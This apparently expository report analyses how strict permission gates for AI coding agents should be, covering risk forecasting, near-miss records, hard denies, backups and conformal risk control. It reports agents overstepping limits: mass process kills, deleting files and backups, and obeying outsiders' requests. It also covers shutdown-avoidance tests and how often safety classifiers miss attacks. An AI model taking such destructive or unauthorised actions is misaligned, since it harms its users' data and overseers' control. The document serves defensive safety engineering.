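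The forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten often missed badly. The average error over all combinations was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50. If 72% of the forecasts were off by at most one power of ten, the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, or a factor of about 3,000. Most of these probabilities were very small, so the average error was still less than two percentage points. That is small enough to ignore when judging whether a query works half the time, but too large for a company whose break-even rate is 1 in 10 million.

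The company also cares less about the single worst query than about the chance of any catastrophe over a whole year. Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk. If query *i* has elicitation probability *p*<sub>i</sub> and each runs once, it is

1 − (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − *p*<sub>n</sub>).

The chance of at least one failure can be high even if no single query is very dangerous. With 100,000 queries that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure, it is 63%. Forecasts of aggregate risk from 1,000 queries were off by an average factor of 20 (1.3 powers of ten). If the company received a forecast of 1 catastrophe in 100 million actions, a tenth of its break-even rate, an error of that size in the wrong direction would put the true rate at 1 in 5 million, twice the break-even rate.

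A smaller experiment did use repeated sampling, with 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries. The average error for the worst query was only 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of about 1.5. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether at least one query would succeed more than half the time. However, these queries were much more likely to succeed because Jones and colleagues counted any answer that contained a telltale keyword as a success.

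The experiments closest to an agent's work concerned power-seeking, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's own data elsewhere. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that turn a general model into a sales or medical assistant, for example, and asked the model multiple-choice questions under each. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were usually very close, with an average error of 0.06 powers of ten. The average error rose to 0.19 when no prompt in the test set had made the model prefer the bad choice, which is when a forecast matters most. These results are encouraging, but answering a multiple-choice question is different from running a command in the middle of a long task.

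The method assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers adapt to a model and that users find new uses for it. Relaxing a gate can also change the mix of work. After such a shift, the ten highest scores in the test set would come from the wrong kind of task, and extrapolating from them would give a more precise but still wrong estimate. Jones and colleagues also extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000, because checking longer forecasts would have required millions or billions of queries.

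Even so, this is the most promising way to learn from disasters that haven't happened. A company could take tasks from its own logs, run each one many times on a copy of its systems, and count how often the agent proposes something catastrophic. It would discover dangerous tasks without risking the real database. But the forecast covers only the agent's proposals. To find the catastrophe rate, the company would still have to multiply by the chance that every safeguard fails, which requires the engineers' analysis.

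### What to write down when a safeguard works

Anthropic describes an internal near-miss that shows how much a useful record has to contain. During a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, the units that run programs on a computing cluster. It had also queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. The auto mode classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

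An override rate would miss this event because no person reversed anything. A list of blocked commands would include it, but perhaps among a hundred blocks that prevented only minor harm, such as a messy folder. Anthropic's description is more informative than either because it identifies the safeguard and the damage that would have followed. However, it doesn't mention whether there were other safeguards in case the classifier failed. If the training jobs had saved their progress an hour earlier and Claude's account had lacked permission to delete them, the event was minor. If the classifier was the last safeguard and no progress had been saved, the chance of losing the work was roughly one in nine, based on the miss rate in Anthropic's study of planted commands.

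A good record would therefore state the worst plausible loss, the safeguard that stopped it, any safeguards that remained, and anything that could have disabled several of them at once. Anthropic's comparison of real sessions uses a scale that would suit the worst plausible loss, where 0 is a fully reversible action in the local workspace, 7 is damage such as deleting rows from a production database, and 10 is irreversible harm to the whole company. The score should reflect the harm a near-miss could have caused, since by definition it caused none.

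Records like these also stay useful when the safeguards change. In tests with synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, improvements to the classifier cut its miss rate from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that the rate would be different on real traffic. But if a company had reliable figures and 100 past near-misses that depended on its classifier, it could recalculate the risk of each one without waiting for new incidents. It could also revise the risks upward after discovering that its backups had not worked for a month.

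The near-misses that would be hardest to record are those in which no safeguard intervened. If the command that erased Matt Shumer's files had run on a new computer with an empty home directory, the log would show a successful cleanup. Nobody would have denied or blocked the command, or restored anything afterwards. To count it as a near-miss, the company would need to compare the folder the agent meant to delete with the one it deleted, even when nothing appears to have gone wrong.

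## What can set strictness when frequencies cannot?

A designer can also set strictness directly from the worst plausible loss, which a good near-miss record includes. Nobody at a company knows how often its agent will try to delete the production database, but any engineer there knows that losing it would do far more harm than losing a temporary folder. The designer can therefore sort actions by how much damage they could do, and let observed frequencies adjust strictness only where mistakes would do little damage.

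### Severity first

The company's break-even rule works for any kind of action. If an action goes wrong with probability *p* and then costs *L*, a reviewer with catch rate *r* prevents an expected loss of *prL*, so a review that costs *c* is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* × *r* > *c*.

A designer who can't measure *p* can still use this rule, because *L* determines how small *p* must be before review stops being worthwhile, and therefore how much evidence the designer needs. The table assumes a perfect reviewer and a review that costs $1.

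| Loss from one mistake | Review is worthwhile if mistakes are more common than | Clean actions needed to show with 95% confidence that they are rarer |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 1 in 20 | about 60 |
| $1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| $10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| $10 million | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |

If the vendor replaces the model every quarter, the company sees at most 250,000 actions from each version. Even if they were all of one kind, counting could justify ending review only where a mistake costs less than about $83,000. For a kind that makes up 1% of actions, the limit is about $830. Above that limit, the company should keep reviewing unless it has other evidence.

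*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes sorting an AI agent's actions into five classes based on whether a mistake can be undone. The agent may freely take actions that change nothing. It may also take actions whose effects it can fully restore, but must then notify the user. If it can only make up for a mistake at a known cost, it asks first or spends from a pre-approved budget. If recovery would need a person or an outside process, it asks every time. It never takes irreversible actions on its own, and it treats any tool it doesn't recognize as irreversible. A company could use override counts to adjust the rules for the second and third classes and keep the rules for the last two fixed.

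They tested a gate based on these classes by replaying 2,158 recorded runs of an older agent. In 29 runs, they linked a successful attack to a particular action. A simple rule that distinguished only reading from writing would have paused for a person's decision before 18 of those actions, and their gate would have paused before all 29. The gate caught the other 11 because it treated a web request as a possible leak once the agent had read some data. In 1,209 harmless runs, it would have paused 1,904 times, only nine more than the simple rule. It would still have interrupted more than one in five harmless actions, and a replay can't show whether people would have made good decisions.

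### When the severity is wrong

This approach relies on a judgment about damage instead of an unknown frequency, and that judgment can also be wrong. Suppose the company takes 100,000 actions a year that it judges would cost $20 each to fix, and one in 1,000 goes wrong. Skipping review saves $100,000 and adds $2,000 in repairs. But if one mistake in 100 is permanent, perhaps because the agent can also delete the backup, the company should expect one $10 million loss a year. It could not detect this risk by counting mistakes, since there would still be about 100 a year, as it expected.

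Classifying these actions too strictly would waste $98,000 a year, about a hundredth of the cost of classifying them too loosely. Because one action in 1,000 goes wrong, review is worthwhile if the average mistake costs more than $1,000. A 1 in 10,000 chance that a mistake is permanent is enough to raise the average that high, so a designer with any real doubt should choose the stricter class.

Such doubts are common. Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets toolmakers label a tool as read-only or destructive. When Waghmare and Sufi translated these labels into their own classes, the results differed from their draft ratings for 118 of 481 tools. Sufi then reviewed 148 of the draft ratings, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, and agreed with 75. Sufi moved 67 of the rest to a stricter class and six to a looser one. This doesn't show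 which ratings were right, but many of the disagreements were about basic matters, such as who could carry out a repair.

A tool's name is also a poor guide to its severity. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) gives the example of a bulk delete, which is much more dangerous without a filter than with one. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades actions by whether they can be reversed, whether they affect other people and whether they give anyone new access. It reserves its highest grade for sequences of increasingly serious actions, such as copying data out and then deleting the original. A gate that grades each action separately would miss these sequences.

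The agent may not become more careful when the stakes are higher. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) added requests from people other than the user to test tasks. Averaged over 16 models, agents carried out these requests in 45.9% of runs when the requested change was reversible and 44.8% when it involved money or credentials. The gate therefore has to apply the severity rating from outside the agent.

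### Prohibitions that approvals cannot relax

For the most severe actions, a designer can set a rule that no number of approvals will change. Claude Code's auto mode has "hard denies", which cover actions such as sending code or passwords to an outside service. According to Anthropic, its classifier is designed never to approve these actions, even if the user asks. A user who still wants to take one has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Organizations can add their own prohibitions.

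Anthropic's analysis of its classifier's mistakes shows why such rules are useful. In most of the missed dangerous actions it examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, one user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier. A gate that learns from approvals can make the same mistake, but a hard deny prevents it by blocking the action regardless of consent.

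A prohibition can be worthwhile even if it is often unnecessary. If a prohibition blocks 2,000 harmless uploads a year, and doing each one by hand takes $5 of somebody's time, it costs the company $10,000 a year. It pays for itself if it prevents one $10 million leak every 1,000 years.

The classifier still has to recognize a prohibited action, and in an earlier test it missed 5.7% of 1,000 invented attempts to leak data. Someone also has to think of the prohibition in advance. Auto mode ignores users' broadest permissions, such as one that allows every Python command, but Anthropic concedes that "any list will inevitably be incomplete". Taking away a permission is more reliable than telling a classifier to block its use, because an agent without the password to a database can't delete the database, however the command is worded.

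Agents also keep trying after a block, so Claude Code hands over to a person after repeated blocks, or ends the process if nobody is there to ask. The person who takes over may be a weaker safeguard than the classifier, as Anthropic's testers were. But someone who knows that the classifier has just blocked the agent several times has more reason to be suspicious than those testers had.

A more basic objection is that blocking an action isn't always safe. *From Refusal to Recovery*, by Pandya, Bland and colleagues, gives the example of an agent that refuses to steer a car heading for an obstacle. They trained a guardrail that predicts when an agent is about to get into trouble and substitutes a safer action. In a simulated driving task, the guardrail reached the goal safely 77.3% of the time, compared with 39.5% for the best general-purpose model they prompted to do the same job. In a shopping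 task, where the agent had to get the cart's total below $50 before checkout, the guardrail succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without special training.

The method needs a simulator that shows the real consequences of each action, and few companies have one for their own servers. Most of a coding agent's actions can wait for a person. The exceptions are jobs that do damage if they stop halfway, such as moving a live database. Before the agent starts one of these, the company should plan a safe way to stop it.

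### Making mistakes recoverable

The company can also reduce the loss itself. At the true catastrophe rate of 1 in 100,000, an unreviewed action has an expected loss of $100. Suppose every catastrophe is a deletion, and copying the data before each action costs 30 cents. If a share *f* of restorations fail, the expected cost of an action is 30 cents plus $100 × *f*, which is less than the $1 cost of a review if *f* is below 0.7%. If about 430 practice restorations all succeeded, the company could be 95% confident that *f* is below that threshold.

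This is much better than needing 30 million clean actions, and the practice endangers nothing. The company only has to measure how often its backups fail, not how often its agent attempts something terrible. The practice has to be realistic, though. PocketOS would have learned little from practicing only with intact backups, because the agent deleted the backups too.

Several systems undo an agent's actions or check whether they can be undone. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's memory and working environment to an earlier checkpoint and keeps a record of what went wrong. *POLAR* (2026) checks before each action whether a sequence of other actions could reverse it. The POLAR paper also describes STRATUS, which keeps a list of completed actions for an "Undo Agent" to reverse, and SagaLLM, which prepares a compensating action for each step, such as a refund for a payment.

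Such systems are still unusual. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works had a way to roll back changes, and even fewer had a way to undo effects outside the agent's own system.

Undoing a mistake can also do new damage. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let someone else edit it too, and then restored the saved original. This erased the other person's work in all eight trials. A method that merged the changes preserved that work in the four trials where the edits were in different paragraphs, and left the file for a person to sort out in the other four. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites research in which restoring an agent's memory to a point before a payment led to a second payment, because the first had already gone through.

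Backups cannot undo a leak. If just one of the company's ten catastrophes a year is a leak, even perfect backups leave an average expected loss of $10 per action. The company would still have to review or block actions that could send data outside.

A delay can make irreversible actions safer. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that holding external actions for checking reduced irreversible mistakes. The delay helps only if the check finds the problem before the action takes effect, so holding an email for an hour does not make it safer if nobody reads it.

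Spending caps work for payments, which *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) classes as irreversible. The cap has to cover everything the agent spends in a day or a week. With only a $10,000 cap on each payment, an agent that repeats the same mistake 1,000 times overnight could still lose $10 million.

All these measures take work to maintain. Anthropic describes its sandbox as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Keeping an agent away from valuable resources also prevents it from doing much useful work with them.

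### Tighten on one warning, loosen by decision

Some risk will remain after these measures, so the gate should still respond to new evidence. For catastrophic actions, it should respond much more to bad news than to good news. Suppose the company is unsure whether its agent's catastrophe rate is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 million. A single catastrophe multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 100, and it would take about 465,000 clean actions to return the odds to where they were. The same is true of a near-miss if near-misses are also 100 times as common at the higher rate.

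A simple policy based on this, similar to Weber and Taneja's, is to tighten the gate after one credible warning and loosen it only when a named person decides to. Mistakenly sending 10,000 actions back to review costs the company $10,000, while wrongly ending review of them has an expected cost of $1 million.

False alarms make this expensive. If one action in 10,000 triggers one, the company has 100 a year. If each sends 1,000 actions back to review, that adds $100,000 and 100,000 prompts for people who may already be tired of answering them. Somebody will then want to loosen the gate, and doing so may be too easy. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have either used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Each click was an explicit decision, but probably not a careful one. A company could require a written reason for loosening the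 gate and make the change expire after a month or when the vendor updates the model.

Even careful decisions can add up to a dangerous change. Safety engineers call this practical drift, in which people relax one safeguard after another to get more work done and the lack of accidents hides the growing risk. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) proposes a way to detect it, using an invented example of an aircraft that steers itself along a runway. If the aircraft's camera-based software loses track of the center line, a safeguard is supposed to switch the software off. In the example, this safeguard worked in 24 of 32 flight tests, and the engineers estimate the chance that the aircraft runs off the side of the runway at 1.6 in 100,000.

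To free the runway sooner, the operators let the aircraft stray farther before the safeguard acts. Over the next ten trips, the aircraft violates the original limit four times. Adding these results to the test data lowers the safeguard's estimated reliability from 75% to 71%. This and a higher estimate of how often the runway markings are hard to see raise the chance of an overrun by 49%, to 2.4 in 100,000, but the official risk category is still "low". The operators then delay the emergency brakes as well, and the chance rises to 24 in 100,000, which is 15 times the original figure and misses the safety target. At that rate, the aircraft would still have a 79% chance of making 1,000 trips without an overrun.

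Denney and Pai stress that the engineers must keep counting violations of the original limit after the operators relax it. If they counted only violations of the new limit, some or all of the four would disappear from the record, and the change would look harmless. A gate that learns from overrides has this problem automatically, because a reviewer can't deny an action that no longer needs review. To avoid the problem, the company would have to keep running the old, stricter rule in the background and count the actions it would have stopped.

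The method depends on a good model of how the safeguards prevent an accident, so it would miss any danger the model leaves out. The example's numbers are illustrative, and Denney and Pai acknowledge doubts about estimating the probability of such rare events. The ratio between the old and new risk may be more trustworthy than either figure, and detecting drift depends on the ratio.

### Tuning a threshold to a target

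Conformal risk control is a more mathematical way to set strictness. It adjusts a threshold until the expected loss is below a chosen target, without assuming any particular shape for the distribution of losses. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start with *n* past cases, called calibration cases, for which the designer knows how much would have been lost at each strictness λ. Call this loss ℓ<sub>i</sub>(λ) for case *i*, and let *B* be the largest loss that any case could cause. The method picks the loosest setting for which

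[ℓ<sub>1</sub>(λ) + ℓ<sub>2</sub>(λ) + … + ℓ<sub>n</sub>(λ) + *B*] / (*n* + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the target. The expected loss on the next case is then at most α.

The extra *B* is the largest possible loss, which the formula uses for the next case because its actual loss is not yet known. If the next case comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to be any of the *n* + 1 cases, and its expected loss is their average. In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues used 1,000 medical images to set a threshold for software that outlines growths in the gut, with a target of missing 10% of each growth. Over 1,000 repetitions, the software missed an average of 9.87%.

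This is an excellent method for ordinary errors. With a loss of 1 for each error and 0 otherwise, a 5% target needs at least 19 calibration cases and a 1% target needs 99. In general, even if none of the past cases caused any loss, the formula requires

*n* ≥ *B* / α − 1.

To keep the expected loss to at most $1 an action when the worst loss is $10 million, the company needs about ten million cases. This is fewer than the 30 million that the rule of three requires, because the guarantee concerns an average rather than 95% confidence. With fewer cases, the method defaults to the strictest setting, which for the company means reviewing everything. If losses have no upper limit, no number of cases is enough. But if permissions limited the worst loss to $10,000, about 10,000 cases would be enough.

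The guarantee also assumes that a stricter setting never causes a larger loss. This assumption fails if blocking a command could leave a database half moved, and Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss can then be almost as high as *B*. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves a weaker guarantee for such situations, under which the expected loss can exceed the target by an amount that shrinks as the number of cases grows.

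Opoku and Banahene (2026) apply the method to agents in *ToolChain-CRC*, using it to decide which complete runs to accept and which to send to a person. They acknowledge that the assumption that new runs resemble old ones often fails for real agents, because tools and users change.

Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, found that an overall target can hide failures in the most dangerous places. In one test, a gate let through bad values in only 2.9% of all fields, well within its overall target of 10%, but it stopped none of the attacks on the fields that determine where an action goes, such as a payment account. Rahman and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold for each type of field. Each type then needs enough cases of its own, but credentials such as passwords appeared at most 22 times in each calibration set. Depending on the model, the lowest target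 they could guarantee for credentials averaged between 6.7% and 63.6%, far above the 1% they wanted. They had to combine credentials with other risky fields, and the combined guarantee doesn't cover credentials separately. Agents also completed only 9.9% of their tasks when the gate rejected suspicious actions, compared with 35.1% without a defense.

Online versions keep adjusting the threshold as results come in. The rule that Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, use is

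λ<sub>t+1</sub> = λ<sub>t</sub> + η(ε − ℓ<sub>t</sub>),

where a higher λ now means a looser setting, ε is the target, η sets the size of the steps and the loss ℓ<sub>t</sub> is between 0 and 1. With a 1% target, each clean action loosens the gate slightly, and one complete failure tightens it by as much as 99 clean actions loosened it. If some setting is known to be safe, the average loss is guaranteed to approach the target or fall below it, even if the agent or its tasks change.

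The guarantee allows some losses. Even if the company starts at a safe setting that takes effect immediately, the limit on total loss after *t* actions is ε*t* + 1, where 1 is a full catastrophe. For a million actions and a target of 1 in 10 million, that is 1.1 catastrophes, or $11 million. The rule also loosens the gate after every clean action until something fails or the gate cannot be loosened further.

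Some online methods even require failures. In *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) study methods that predict a range and must keep the long-run error rate from going much above or below a target. This makes sense for a weather forecast, because a range that is never wrong is probably too wide to be useful. A gate with the same guarantee would have to let catastrophes through at about the target rate, even if it could have prevented them all.

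Newer versions also account for the size of losses. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) controls the severity of violations as well as their frequency, and *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) controls the average of the worst losses. The second still requires bounded losses for its guarantee, and it learns from losses that have already happened.

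### The cost of a strict gate

Strict gates only protect people who leave them on, and 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Anthropic also reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written their own rules letting shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Most of these rules are very broad: about 5% of users allow every shell command, and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive.

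A looser gate that people keep on can be safer than a strict one they switch off. Suppose a strict gate stops 99% of dangerous actions, but users bypass it in 25% of sessions. If the danger is the same in every session, it stops 74% overall. A looser gate that stops 89% of dangerous actions but is bypassed in only 5% of sessions stops 85% overall. The looser gate stops more dangerous actions as long as users bypass it in less than about 17% of sessions.

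Anthropic makes a similar argument for auto mode. It calls the classifier a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip all checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully approve every action. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because tired engineers were starting to bypass permissions. Anthropic also says that people who use auto mode at its business customers complete about 25% more code changes, though those who chose it may have been more productive anyway. This evidence comes from the company that sells the product, and none of it shows how many people would stop bypassing checks if the checks were looser.

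Of the company's ten catastrophic actions a year, the strict gate in this example would let through about 2.6 and the looser one about 1.5. The looser gate is better, but its expected loss is still $15 million. A strict gate that nobody could bypass would let through 0.1, for an expected loss of $1 million. The company doesn't have to apply the same strictness to every action, though. It can use override counts to remove prompts about recoverable actions, which would give people less reason to switch the gate off. For the few actions that could destroy the business, it can rely on limits that don't depend on prompts, such as an agent account without permission to delete the production database or its backups.
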